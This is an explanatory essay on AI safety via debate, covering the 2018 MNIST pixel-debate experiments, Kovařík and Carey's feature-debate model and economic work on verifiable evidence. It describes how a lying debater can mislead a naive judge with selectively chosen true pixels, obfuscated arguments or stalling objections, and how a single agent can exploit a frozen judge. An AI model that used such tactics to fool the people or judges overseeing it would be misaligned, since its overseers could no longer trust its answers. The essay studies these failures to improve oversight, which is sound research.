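With 1,000 rollouts per move, the search can test every possible last pixel of a six-pixel game, but it has only about seven rollouts for each possible opening pixel. The second player's last move is therefore nearly perfect, while the first player's opening is little more than a guess. More rollouts improve the opening, but the last move has little room for improvement.

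If this is the whole explanation, the order of play should matter little once both players search well. In the 2018 results, order did make little difference in games with precommitment. Without precommitment, however, gaps of 14 to 17 points remained at 10,000 rollouts.

The replication cannot rule out gaps of that size at 10,000 rollouts. If the two orders of play are treated as separate samples of 100 images, the standard error of the difference between them is 6 or 7 points, so a true gap of 14 points could easily be measured as 5. The gaps in 2018 may have come from search that was too weak, as the team's conjecture implies. But a liar that has not committed to a digit may also gain a real advantage from seeing the honest player's pixels first, which more search would not remove. Playing the six-pixel game without precommitment at 100,000 rollouts on all 10,000 test images, in both orders,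 would help settle the question and would take about 12 billion calls to the judge.

### Clothing instead of digits

Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST, but its ten classes are items such as trousers, sneakers and bags. The honest player won somewhat less often on these images in every condition.

The team mainly attributed this to clothing filling more of the picture than a pen stroke does, which gives the players more pixels to choose from and makes the search tree larger. They estimated that each position had roughly ten times as many moves. That must be too high as an average, because an image has only 784 pixels, about five times the 150 or so nonzero pixels of a typical digit. But even doubling the available pixels makes the tree for a six-move game about 64 times as large.

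Search errors hurt the honest player more than the liar, because the liar needs only one of the nine false classes to succeed. The size of the search tree alone does not explain why the honest player did worse, since the liar has to search the same tree.

The classes are also harder to tell apart. A shirt shares most of its outline with a T-shirt or a coat, so a liar can reveal many pixels that fit both the true class and a false one. In *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a classifier given whole images at reduced resolution correctly labeled 99.2% of the digits but only 90.5% of the clothing. Stronger search would help with the larger tree, but it would not make the classes easier to tell apart.

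### Training a classifier without labels

The 2018 experiment tested debates but did not use them to train anything, although training is their purpose in the original proposal. The camp team built a small version of this missing step, which Kovařík and Carey cite as a demonstration of how debate can train an image classifier. The new classifier saw complete images but never received their true labels. It learned as follows:

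1. The classifier looks at an image and proposes a label.
2. Two players debate the label before a judge that sees six pixels. One player defends the label, and the other wins if the judge's top class is anything else.
3. If the label wins, the program adjusts the classifier's weights to make that label more likely for the image. If the label loses, the weights stay as they are.

The opponent did not have to commit to a rival label, which kept the program simple and meant that each proposal needed one debate instead of nine. True labels still entered the process indirectly, because the judge had learned from labeled images.

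Training was stable over several runs, and the classifier named the right digit significantly more often than an honest player won the corresponding debates used to train it. The team thought some of the debates' errors probably canceled out during training.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that, for a group of similar-looking 5s, the label 5 wins 60% of its debates, the label 6 wins 24%, and each of the other eight labels wins 2%. At first the classifier proposes all ten labels equally often, so 60% of the winning labels are 5s. Suppose it then proposes labels in proportion to how often they won. The classifier now proposes 5 more often than any other label, and 5 also wins more often when proposed, so its share of the winning labels rises to about 86% in the second round and 94% in the third. The classifier is approaching the label that wins most often, even though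 the debates are no more reliable than before.

So the true label only has to win more often than any false label on images that look alike to the classifier, even if it wins less than half of its debates. Errors that vary from one such image to the next cancel out, but the classifier learns consistent ones. For example, if a liar could reliably make the judge mistake a certain style of 4 for a 9, the classifier would learn to call those images 9s, and more training would only make it more confident.

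The experiment gives little evidence that skilled debating contributed to this success. To save computing time, the players used only 100 rollouts per move, and the team judged from its win-rate curves that their debates would train the classifier about as well as randomly chosen pixels would. The team expected stronger players to improve accuracy but did not train the classifier on their debates.

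### Would agents choose the true answer?

The original proposal lets the debating agents choose their own answers. In 2018 the experimenters assigned the label instead, and in the training experiment a separate classifier chose it. The camp team defined the *truth-promotion likelihood* to describe what agents that choose their own answers would do.

Suppose two agents each choose an answer and then debate. For every pair of answers, a table records the first agent's expected result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Choosing an answer is then a game with these results as payoffs, in which each agent may randomize among answers. The truth-promotion likelihood is the probability that an agent names the true answer at an equilibrium of this game, picked at random if there are several. The team calls a debate truth-promoting if the only equilibrium is for both agents to name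 the true answer.

Here is an invented table for an image of a 5, with only three possible answers:

| First agent's answer | Second agent says 5 | Second agent says 6 | Second agent says 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (true) | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 6 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 8 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The 5 beats the 6, the 6 beats the 8, and the 8 beats the 5, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that always gave the same answer would lose to an opponent that gave the answer that beats it, so at equilibrium each agent picks each answer a third of the time, and the truth-promotion likelihood is one third. If the 8 also beat the 6, both agents would always answer 8 and the likelihood would be zero.

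The true answer can therefore win most of its debates without being the one that agents choose. Suppose the true digit beats eight of the nine false ones but loses to the ninth, which beats every other digit. Against a randomly chosen false digit, the true one would win 8/9 of the time, or 88.9% (the match with the 2018 result is a coincidence). But if both agents could choose which digit to argue for, they would both choose the false digit that beats all the others every time.

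Even if the true answer won only 51% of its debates against each lie, telling the truth would still be the only equilibrium. But agents that learn from experience would find such a small advantage hard to detect, because it takes about 10,000 debates for a 51% win rate to be two standard errors above 50%.

The 2018 win rate with precommitment is a stricter measure than an average over lies, because the honest player had to beat all nine lies to win an image. With six pixels, it won 87.4% of images when it moved first. If the search had been perfect, it would also have won those images when moving second, and the truth would have been the only equilibrium for them. On the other images, at least one lie does as well as the truth or better when each player is equally likely to move first. Which label agents would choose on those images, if free to choose, depends partly on how the lies do against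 each other, which Irving and colleagues did not test.

The camp team did not measure the truth-promotion likelihood either, because it would have taken too much computing. Counting both orders of play, testing the true digit against every wrong digit takes 18 games per image, and testing every pair of digits takes 90.

A more direct test is to let an agent choose its answer and then check whether that answer is true. *My personal research agenda version 1* reports such a test on MNIST images divided into 36 regions. Player A names a digit and reveals regions to raise the judge's probability for it. Player B doesn't name a digit, and reveals regions to lower that probability. In one version, A reveals all its regions before B responds, and in another they alternate over four turns. The program works backward from the last move to find the digit that gives A the best result if both players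 play perfectly.

A's chosen digit was correct about 95% as often as a classifier that saw the whole image. This is encouraging for honesty, but the experiment did not repeat the 2018 game. Each region contains several pixels, so a player that reveals part of a stroke also shows the judge any black pixels beside it, which players could not reveal in 2018.

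## Why did true pixels favor the honest player?

The honest player had an advantage because the players could not fake a pixel, each could reveal what the other left out, and on most images the best pixels for the true digit were stronger evidence than the best pixels for any false one. The rules guaranteed the first two conditions. The third depended on the images and the judge, and the 88.9% win rate roughly measures how often it held.

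If the players could paint any gray value anywhere, they would have the same moves whatever the image showed. The honest player would win only half the time on average, as in a debate about a coin flip that the judge never sees.

### Worlds, features and beliefs

Kovařík and Carey used feature debates, their mathematical model of the pixel game, to study when such games lead to the truth. A world w is a list of features w₁, w₂, w₃, …, each a number between 0 and 1. In the pixel game, the world is an image and the features are its pixels. The judge knows in advance how likely each possible world is (the prior) but not which one is the actual world. The correct answer to the question is the value of a function f(w), also between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the image shows a 5.

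Both players see the whole world. They name their answers, a₁ and a₂, at the same time, and then take turns revealing N features each, with chance deciding who starts. The judge's final belief is the average of f over all worlds that fit the revealed features, weighted by the prior:

f̂ = E[f(w) | revealed features]

Player 1 receives |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|, and player 2 receives the negative of that. Each player therefore does better when the judge's final belief, f̂, is near its own answer and far from its opponent's. The judge correctly uses the features it sees but, like the frozen judge of 2018, ignores that the players selected them.

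The player with the higher answer tries to raise f̂ and the other tries to lower it. If both play perfectly, the final belief can take only two values, depending on who starts:

- L = max min … max min f̂, if the player who wants a high belief starts
- U = min max … min max f̂, if the player who wants a low belief starts

Each expression has 2N steps, one per revealed feature. In L, the first player picks the feature that leads to the highest final belief, knowing that the second will reply with the one that leads to the lowest, and they alternate this way until the last step. Moving second is never a disadvantage in this model, so L is at most U.

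The players also have to decide which answers to name. Because the starting order is random, the final belief is L half the time and U half the time, so the best answers are those with the smallest total distance from L and U. Every answer from L to U has the same total, and every answer outside that range has a larger one. Good players therefore name answers from L to U, and the largest error they can cause is the distance from the true value f(w) to the farther of L and U.

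### When one player can reveal everything

Kovařík and Carey prove that debate leads to the truth if the question depends on no more than N features, because either player then has enough turns to reveal all of them alone. Once they are all visible, the judge's belief equals f(w), and no further reveals can change it.

The player who wants a high belief can therefore keep the final belief at or above f(w), and its opponent can use the same method to keep it at or below f(w). So L and U both equal f(w), and the true answer is the only best one.

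For example, suppose three features are each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and f is their average. If their values are (1, 1, 0), the true answer is 2/3. With one turn each, one player reveals a 1 and the other reveals the 0. The judge counts the hidden feature as 1/2, so it wrongly estimates f as 1/2. With two turns each, one player reveals both 1s. The other reveals the 0 and then has to use its remaining turn on something irrelevant, so the judge arrives at 2/3.

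Two turns happened to be enough in that world, but the theorem guarantees success only with three. For some questions, having one turn too few makes the result as wrong as possible.

This theorem cannot explain the 2018 result, because those debates ended after each player had revealed only two or three pixels, long before the whole image was visible.

### Adding up independent evidence

Kovařík and Carey get a result for short debates by assuming that each feature is independent evidence. Suppose the judge has to decide between a 5 and a 6. Independence means that once the digit is known, one feature gives no further information about another. By Bayes' rule, each revealed feature then multiplies the odds of a 5 by a fixed ratio:

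new odds = old odds × P(feature | 5) / P(feature | 6)

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. If ev is the logarithm of a feature's ratio and p₀ is the logarithm of the odds before the debate, the judge's log-odds after n features are

p₀ + ev₁ + ev₂ + … + evₙ

A positive ev supports the 5, a negative one supports the 6, and a feature with an ev of zero is irrelevant. Because a feature's value never depends on what else is visible, the players have no reason to react to each other. Each reveals the strongest pieces on its own side, and the final log-odds are

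p₀ + (the N strongest pieces for the 5) − (the N strongest pieces for the 6)

Suppose the image is a 5 and the judge starts with even odds, so p₀ is 0. The honest player's three best pixels add 1.2, 0.9 and 0.7 to the log-odds of a 5, and the liar's subtract 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. The final log-odds are 2.8 − 1.3 = 1.5, or odds of about 4.5 to 1, which gives the 5 a probability of about 82%. If the honest player had no turns, the log-odds would be −1.3 and the probability only 21%.

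The unrevealed pixels also count toward the true answer. Suppose they would have added 0.9 for the 5 and 0.3 for the 6. With all the evidence, the log-odds would be 2.1 and the probability 89%. The debate's error is the difference between 0.9 and 0.3, which is 0.6. A short debate can therefore leave out a lot of evidence and still be accurate, if the omitted evidence roughly cancels out.

If both players reveal their strongest pieces first, the debate can sometimes stop early. After two turns each, the 5 in the example leads by 2.1 − 1.2 = 0.9. The liar's last piece can be worth at most 0.4, because its previous piece was worth 0.4, so the liar can no longer win.

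The same reasoning limits how far the verdict can be from the full evidence, but the limit is useful only when few features remain hidden. The weakest piece the honest player revealed shifted the log-odds by 0.7. If the image had 150 relevant pixels, the 144 hidden ones could in principle shift the log-odds by up to 144 × 0.7, or about 101, which is too loose a limit to rule out any verdict.

This model describes handwritten digits only partly. Precommitment games used the same kind of score, because the difference between two of the judge's logits is its log-odds for those two digits. But neighboring pixels in a stroke are not independent, so a second pixel from the same bar adds less evidence than the first.

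If the model is right, the order of play should make no difference in a contest between two digits. With precommitment, the 2018 win rates for the two orders differed by only about 3 percentage points. This is consistent with the evidence being roughly additive, but doesn't prove it.

### Why the true digit tends to have better pixels

Pixels that are more common in 5s than in 6s count as evidence for a 5, and real 5s have more of them. As an invented example, suppose 16% of the nonzero pixels in 5s are at the top right, compared with 4% in 6s. The percentages are reversed at the bottom left, and the other 80% are distributed the same way in both digits. A top-right pixel adds log(16/4), or about 1.4, to the evidence for a 5, and a bottom-left pixel adds the same amount to the evidence for a 6. A typical 5 with 150 nonzero pixels has 24 at the top right and 6 at the bottom left.

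A randomly drawn pixel therefore favors the true digit on average, as long as the judge knows roughly how common each pixel is in each class. This is why the 2018 judge did far better than chance with random pixels.

In a debate, however, the honest player needs a few pixels that are individually stronger than the liar's best, not just more good pixels. In this example, the honest player reveals three top-right pixels, the liar reveals three bottom-left ones, and they cancel exactly. The honest player's 24 pixels give it no advantage over the liar's 6 because neither side runs out in three turns.

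The experiment showed that handwritten digits usually contain such pixels, at least for that judge. No theorem guarantees that real images in general do, so the win rate could be quite different for another kind of image, even under the same rules.

### Could the players be allowed to lie?

In Kovařík and Carey's model, the players can only reveal true features. Kovařík and Carey left out false statements about features because a player would not benefit from lying if the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can then check it and punish the liar.

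In this kind of pixel game, a player would announce a position and a gray value instead of revealing the pixel. If the value were false, the opponent would object, the judge would look at the real pixel, and the liar would lose. The judge would need only the one check per debate that the model allows, because the opponent can point the judge to a false claim.

The rules would need to make a player lose for objecting to a true claim, since otherwise a liar could waste the judge's only check. They would also need to let the opponent object after the last claim, or the player who moves last could lie safely.

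The threat of being caught deters fake pixels because the opponent can see the image. Suppose the liar would win 11% of games with true pixels and every game in which a fake one went unnoticed. Faking a pixel would then improve its chances unless the judge caught the fake at least 89% of the time. A judge that checked one of six claims at random would catch a single fake pixel only one time in six, while the opponent can identify it every time.

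A ban on fake pixels is not strictly necessary, as long as the judge can look at a real pixel when the players disagree. Irving and colleagues relied on this in their version for people, where a player could describe a pixel falsely but the opponent could reveal it.

Evidence can still be informative even if it might be forged. Lipman (2002), in *Language and Economics*, gives the example of a house deed. If forgery is impossible, the deed proves that the person named on it owns or has owned a home. If forgery is possible, it proves only that either this is true or someone has committed forgery, but that still rules out some possibilities.

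Neither Irving and colleagues nor Kovařík and Carey tested a game that allowed fake pixels and kept the other rules. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019) made a comparable change in a laboratory experiment, varying whether messages were verifiable while keeping the structure of preferences and information the same. But their game has a sender and a receiver, with no opposing player to expose a lie.

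Experimenters could easily adapt the 2018 program to test the argument about punishable lies directly. They could let each player alter one of its pixels, first with no way to object and then with one check by the judge. If the argument is right, the honest player's win rate should drop in the first version and largely recover in the second.

### What economists know about verifiable evidence

Economists studied similar situations long before the pixel game, with courts, lobbying and regulation in mind. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information if it can be verified. They found that a well-informed decision maker who thinks strategically may not need competition.

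If a seller can prove a product's quality on a scale from 1 to 10, a buyer who sees no proof might assume the quality is average, so a seller with a 10 will show the proof. The buyer can then conclude that a silent seller has at most a 9, which gives sellers with a 9 a reason to show their proof too. The same reasoning continues down the scale until the buyer can conclude that a silent seller has a 1.

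A buyer can draw conclusions from what a seller leaves out only if the buyer knows what the seller could have shown and what the seller wants. The pixel judge knew neither of these things about the players, and drew no conclusion from the pixels they didn't reveal.

Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is generally not enough when the decision maker is less sophisticated or less well informed, but that it can reduce the need for both knowledge and sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In a zero-sum game, whenever the judge is about to decide wrongly, one player would gain from the right decision and so has a reason to supply the missing evidence. Kovařík and Carey's proof uses the same idea and has the same limitation, which is that this player needs enough turns to supply the evidence.

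*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) extended this work to parties that also choose what information to gather. In its model, each party can add to the information that the others reveal but cannot take any away. As a result, more competition never makes the set of possible outcomes less informative. Under some technical conditions, two parties with completely opposed interests together reveal all the information.

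The asymmetry also holds in the pixel game, where neither player can hide a pixel the other has revealed. But in Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, the decision maker interprets all evidence correctly, and the parties can provide as much as they like without penalty. A judge that treats selected pixels as random can move further from the truth when it sees another pixel.

Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, studied a decision maker much closer to the pixel judge. In their model of a civil trial, the jury is biased by its prior beliefs and treats the evidence as a random sample, although the two sides have selected it. The jury still reaches the decision that full information would support, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

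This is encouraging for naive judges, but the reason may not carry over to the pixel game. Froeb and Kobayashi's litigants pay for their evidence and decide how much to produce, while the players in the pixel game have a fixed number of free moves. A litigant with a strong case can therefore produce more evidence, but the honest player gets three pixels however strong its case is.

### Debates with room for two arguments

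*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) studies a judge who can hear only a small part of the evidence. A question has five aspects, each favoring debater 1 or debater 2, and the judge wants to rule for the debater favored by most of them. The debaters know all five aspects and cannot lie, but they can mention only aspects in their own favor, and the judge has time for only two arguments in total.

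There are 32 possible combinations of aspects. Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the rules that would produce the fewest wrong verdicts:

| Form of debate | Wrong verdicts in 32 cases |
|---|---|
| One debater gives both arguments | 4 |
| Both debaters give one argument at the same time | 5 |
| One debater replies to the other | 3 |

In the best version, debater 1 names an aspect and debater 2 wins only with particular replies:

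| Debater 1 names | Debater 2 wins by naming |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

If debater 1 names aspect 1 and debater 2 replies with aspect 4, the judge concludes that debater 2 could not name aspect 2 and rules for debater 1. This rule gives the wrong result in three cases. If debater 1 has only aspects 1 and 2, or only 3 and 4, it wins when it should lose, because debater 2 does not have the required reply. If debater 1 has aspects 1, 3 and 5, it loses despite having a majority, because debater 2 can answer each of them with 2 or 4.

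A judge who only counted arguments would do far worse. In 30 of the 32 cases, each debater has at least one aspect in its favor, so the count would be one against one. Deciding those cases by coin flip would produce 15 wrong verdicts on average. The judge in Glazer and Rubinstein's model avoids most of these mistakes by using what a debater's choice of argument reveals about the arguments it did not make.

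People seem to judge a reply partly by how it relates to the argument it answers. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students how to answer an expert report that favored a rival television channel's programs on Tuesday. The students could cite an equally favorable report about their own channel's programs on Wednesday or Thursday, and about 69% thought Wednesday was the better reply. The pixel judge could not reason this way because it did not know which pixels were replies, so it had to decide from the pixels alone.

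Even the three remaining mistakes disappear if the debaters can make claims as well as present evidence. Debater 1 lists three aspects that supposedly favor it, and debater 2 wins only by showing that one of them does not. Debater 2 can do this exactly when the list is false, so one piece of evidence is enough to settle the question.

Lipman has a more extreme example. A judge has to set damages at a whole number from 1 to 1,000. The plaintiff wants a high number and has no evidence. The defendant wants a low one and can disprove any wrong number, but each piece of evidence rules out only one. If the judge hears two pieces of evidence from the defendant, 998 numbers remain possible. Suppose instead that the plaintiff names a number, and the judge accepts it unless the defendant refutes it, in which case the judge assumes whatever is worst for the plaintiff. The plaintiff then does best by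 telling the truth. The judge is better off with this one claim and one reply than with 500 pieces of evidence from the defendant.

Lipman and Seppi's *Partial Provability in Communication Games* shows that such rules can reveal the truth even when the parties can prove very little. The speakers in *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) also have conflicting interests. The first speaker's report determines how much the second has to prove, and both report truthfully.

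In the pixel game, a player could only claim that the image showed a particular digit, and making the liar commit to a digit already helped the honest player. A player could not claim, for example, that the top right of the image was empty, a claim its opponent could have disproved by revealing one pixel.

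## When can true pixels still mislead the judge?

Some lies were hard to refute because the honest player could not show that part of an image was empty. Irving and colleagues found that most successful lies in the six-pixel game with precommitment were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The judge was particularly easy to convince that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9.

### Lies that an empty space would refute

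An 8 has strokes in most of the places where a 5 does, plus two more that close its loops at the upper right and lower left, so almost every light pixel in a 5 also fits an 8. Likewise, a 4 with an open top looks much like a 9 with a piece missing. The best evidence against the 8 is the black pixels in the 5's two gaps, but the players could reveal only nonzero pixels. Irving and colleagues think this restriction probably caused the pattern.

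Invented numbers can illustrate how much the honest player may have lost. Suppose a square in the lower left is light in 90% of 8s and 5% of 5s. Showing that it is black would add log(0.95/0.10), or about 2.3, to the log-odds of a 5. If a square on the 5's own stroke is light in 80% of 5s and 60% of 8s, showing that it is light would add only log(0.80/0.60), or about 0.3. The black pixel would provide as much evidence as about eight such light pixels, more than the honest player could show in its three turns.

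The opposite lie is much harder, because if the image is an 8 and the liar calls it a 5, the honest player can reveal a light pixel in the lower left, where a 5 has none. The restriction therefore helped lies that add strokes to a digit, but not lies that remove them. This fits the results, since 8s and 9s have closed loops that other digits lack. By the same reasoning, a 3 should be easy to pass off as an 8.

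The judge's errors on random pixels were spread fairly widely over the digits, so a general tendency to see 8s and 9s is unlikely to explain why the lies were concentrated on those digits. The rules may explain part of the concentration. The liar always got the benefit of whichever false digit worked best, so a digit that worked slightly better than the others on many images could account for most of its wins.

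Other work on MNIST confirms that empty space matters to image classifiers. In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) looked for the smallest set of background pixels that would change a neural network's answer if filled in. For one image of a 3, these pixels formed a short horizontal line at the top, which would have turned the 3 into a 5. They compare this to diagnosing a patient with cough, cold and fever, which fit both flu and pneumonia. The doctor decides on flu because the patient has no sputum or chills. A doctor who could mention only the symptoms a patient has could not make that argument.

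Irving and colleagues did not repeat the game with black pixels allowed, so their explanation remains untested. Allowing black pixels would probably not protect the judge from deception. In *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, agents could reveal any part of an image, including empty parts, and a single agent could still exploit a judge trained on random evidence.

### Chosen pixels treated as random ones

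The 2018 judge, like the one Kovařík and Carey modeled, treated the pixels the agents chose as if they had been selected at random. The resulting error can be large even when every pixel is genuine.

Suppose a certain kind of pixel makes up 1% of the light pixels in 5s and 4% of those in 6s. If both digits are equally likely beforehand and a light pixel drawn at random is of this kind, the odds are 4 to 1 in favor of a 6, a probability of 80%.

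Suppose a player wants the judge to say 6 and looks through all 150 light pixels for one of this kind. If the pixels are independent, the player will find at least one in 99.8% of 6s (1 − 0.96¹⁵⁰) and in 78% of 5s (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰). The correct odds that the image is a 6 are therefore only 1.28 to 1, a probability of 56%. A judge that assumes the pixel was chosen at random still arrives at 80%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) describes the same problem with a salesman and a box that may contain a diamond. The salesman can't lie, but he can leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. The buyer can't inspect the box to weigh all the signs, and hears only the ones that help the sale.

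A judge that knows how the players select evidence can sometimes learn from items that reveal nothing by themselves. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which each object consists of two numbers. The object (3, 4) belongs to one class and (3, 2) to the other, so a 3 alone does not identify the class. But if the honest player always reveals the smaller number and the judge sees only a 3, the hidden number must be larger, so the object is (3, 4). The liar cannot prevent this inference, because revealing the 4 would only confirm it.

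The 2018 judge could not use a convention like this. It also gave too much weight to selected pixels from both players. If it overestimated both sides equally, the errors canceled out and the right digit could still win. The errors can mislead the judge when one side's evidence is concentrated in a few strong pixels and the other side's is spread over many weak ones.

### Many weak pixels against a few strong ones

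Suppose 40 pixels favor the true digit by 0.1 each in log-odds, and three favor the false digit by 0.5 each. The judge starts with even odds, and the pixels are independent, so their log-odds add up as in Kovařík and Carey's formula.

| Pixels the judge sees | For the truth | For the lie | Log-odds of the truth | Probability of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 43 | 4.0 | 1.5 | +2.5 | 92% |
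| Three from each player | 0.3 | 1.5 | −1.2 | 23% |

The full evidence clearly supports the true digit, but the liar wins the debate every time. The honest player has made no mistake, since none of its other pixels is stronger than the three it revealed.

On this image, debate does worse than showing the judge random pixels. Six pixels drawn at random from the 43 would include none of the liar's three about 63% of the time, and the judge would then favor the truth. The judge would be undecided 32% of the time and wrong 5% of the time.

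More turns would eventually fix the problem, because the liar has nothing left to add after three turns, while the honest player gains 0.1 with each pixel. If the liar can use its remaining turns on irrelevant pixels, the honest player needs 16 turns to take the lead.

Irving and colleagues suggest a quicker way to combine many pieces of evidence, in which one player states a summary and the other challenges whichever part it considers wrong. The players in the pixel game had no way to state a total. If they had, the honest player could have claimed that its 40 pixels were worth 4.0 together. If the liar disputed that total, at most six halvings would narrow the dispute to one pixel, as in the prime-counting game. Irving and colleagues note that this method works when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they are unsure whether it works in general.

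A judge can also be right on most images and always wrong on a few. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this with 14 pictures of fish and fruit. The first class contains six pictures with one fish each and one picture with six fruits. The second contains six pictures with one fruit each and one picture with six fish. A judge that sees a single item does best to answer "first class" for a fish and "second class" for a fruit, which is right for 12 of the 14 pictures. But on the picture with six fish, every item the honest player could reveal leads to the wrong answer. If the honest player could reveal two items, it could show two fish and prove that the picture belongs to the second class.

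### Questions that a short debate gets wrong

So far, each pixel has favored one side by a fixed amount. Kovařík and Carey also constructed questions in which the meaning of one feature depends on others, to show how badly a debate can go. As before, each player can reveal N features, and a player can always waste a turn by revealing an irrelevant one.

**Everything has to be true.** The first question asks whether all of K features equal 1:

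φ = W₁ ∧ W₂ ∧ … ∧ W_K

Suppose the judge must decide whether all K relevant features of an image equal 1. If they do, the honest player must reveal all K to prove it, while the liar only has to avoid revealing any of them. For example, say there are four features, each with a 1% chance of being 1, and each player has three turns. The honest player can reveal only three 1s, and the judge still thinks there is only a 1% chance that the last feature is also 1. The true answer is yes, so the judge's belief is off by 0.99.

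If one of the features is not 1, the honest player can easily settle the same question by revealing that feature. Similarly, a single gap should be enough to refute the claim that a 5 is an 8, because an 8 needs both loops to be closed. The 2018 rules took away this simple refutation by banning players from revealing black pixels.

**Every feature can reverse the answer.** The second question asks whether the number of 1s among K features is odd, a function that computer scientists call exclusive-or:

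ψ = xor(W₁, W₂, …, W_K)

If each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the judge learns nothing about the answer until it has seen all of them. With three features, for instance, revealing a 1 and a 0 makes the count of 1s odd so far, but the third feature is equally likely to keep it odd or make it even. If neither player can reveal all K features alone, either can keep the judge's belief at 1/2 by wasting its turns. The best answer for both players is then 1/2, although the true answer is always 0 or 1.

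The judge can also be confidently wrong. Suppose there are three features, each with only a 1% chance of being 1, but all three happen to be 1. The judge expects every hidden feature to be 0, so each reveal comes as a surprise:

| Features revealed | Judge's belief that the number of 1s is odd |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| 1 | 98% |
| 1, 1 | 1% |
| 1, 1, 1 | 100% |

If each player has one turn, the winner depends on who moves last. Irving and colleagues see this sort of swing in the judge's opinion as a sign that a debate is not working. They note that experimenters can look for it by asking the judge's opinion after each statement.

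**An objection takes time to answer.** The third construction multiplies an ordinary question f by a stalling function S(x, y) of two additional features. S is 0 if x is 1 and y is not, and 1 otherwise, so x = 1 is a problem that y = 1 solves. Both values are extremely unlikely in advance, so the judge can ignore S at first. But once the liar reveals that x is 1, the judge's belief drops to zero, and it recovers only if the honest player reveals that y is also 1.

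The passport objection in the vacation example takes one turn to answer, so it is harmless if the honest player has a turn to spare. A player that needs three turns to prove its case and has four can answer one such objection but not two. Kovařík and Carey also describe a stronger version, in which a single objection needs k separate replies. The liar loses little by spending its turns on these objections, because it has no case to prove.

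A related problem can occur when people or language models argue in words. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) discusses how a dishonest debater can force a draw with an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw the opponent cannot identify. It proposes a form of debate in which one agent splits its argument into smaller claims and the other assigns a probability to each. The rewards are meant to make obfuscation a losing strategy.

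Kovařík and Carey use the first two questions to show how much debate's reliability depends on having enough turns. Debate is reliable if the answer depends on at most N features, but if it depends on N + 1, the error in the worst world can be 1, the largest possible. Their proof uses the question of whether N + 1 features all equal exactly 1 when each can take any value from 0 to 1. The judge considers this impossible until it sees the last feature. For the exclusive-or question, where 0s and 1s are equally likely, the error is 1/2 in every world, and so also on average.

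These cases are deliberately extreme, and most digits are not like them. If recognizing a digit were an exclusive-or problem, the 2018 judge would have learned nothing from six random pixels and would have been right about 10% of the time instead of 59.4%.

### Playing both orders as a check

In practice, nobody would know which features matter or whether the players had enough turns. Kovařík and Carey suggest testing how much the result changes when the other player moves first, which doesn't require knowing the true answer.

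In their model, good players name answers from L to U, where L and U are the final beliefs that the two orders of play produce. If the two players name different answers in this range, whoever argues second gains the difference between them. Players can name either L or U, and at least one of these must be wrong by at least half the distance between them. In the example with three surprising 1s and one turn each, L is about 3% and U is 98%, so players who argue perfectly could still name an answer that is wrong by at least 47 percentage points.

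A large advantage from moving last is therefore a sign of an unreliable debate, but a small one does not show that the debate is reliable. When 40 weak pixels compete with three strong ones, the judge ends at 23% in either order. Checking for late swings would not help either, because the judge favors the lie from the liar's first pixel onward. The question of whether all features equal 1 also gives the same wrong result in both orders.

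The 2018 win rates show how much this test could have detected. With perfect search, an honest player that wins when moving first also wins when moving second, so each image would belong to one of three groups:

| Pixels | Precommitment | Honest player wins in both orders | Wins only when moving second | Loses in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | no | 51.0% | 17.4% | 31.6% |
| 4 | yes | 83.8% | 2.9% | 13.3% |
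| 6 | no | 67.4% | 14.1% | 18.5% |
| 6 | yes | 87.4% | 3.0% | 9.6% |

The test correctly identifies games without precommitment as less reliable. They have much larger gaps between the two orders, and the honest player wins them less often. Weak search also favors the second player and may cause part of each gap, so a gap does not prove that the evidence is unstable.

The test is much less useful for finding individual images that the judge gets wrong. With six pixels and precommitment, it would flag only the 3.0% of images where the order changes the winner. It would miss another 9.6%, where the liar wins in both orders. If the experimenters had discarded the flagged images, the honest player would have won 90.1% of the rest, compared with its average of 88.9% on all images. Many of the false 8s and 9s are probably among the images the test would miss, because a player that is not allowed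 to reveal black pixels cannot show a gap in either order.

Longer debates could expose some of these errors. Irving and colleagues say that by the end of a successful debate, further arguments should no longer be convincing. The pixel debates had probably not reached that point, because the honest win rate with precommitment was higher with six pixels than with four. However, some of that increase may reflect differences between the two judges.

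## Does debate beat a single agent that chooses the pixels?

Debate beat a single agent when the agents played as well as possible against a frozen judge. The 2018 experiment had no condition in which one agent chose all the evidence, but *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* (2026) added one to a later version of the game. On MNIST, a single agent that looked for the most convincing evidence named the right digit on 90.44% of the test images, compared with 95.30% when an opponent chose half of the evidence. Averaging the judge's verdicts over every possible set of evidence, with no opponent, gave 93.53%, so a simpler method achieved most of debate's gain over the single agent.

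### Four cells out of 36

The 2026 study divided each image into 36 cells of several pixels each, and the judge saw four of them. The images came from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. For each dataset, a small neural network learned to classify images from four random cells, then served as the judge without further training.

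Each collection also had a whitened version, which removed the simplest differences between classes. In ordinary MNIST, the average 5 looks like a blurry 5, so a judge can learn a lot from the brightness of each part of the image. Whitening gave every class the same average image and removed the correlations between pixels within each class. A classifier that only adds up weighted pixel values can then do no better than guess, so the judge has to rely on subtler patterns.

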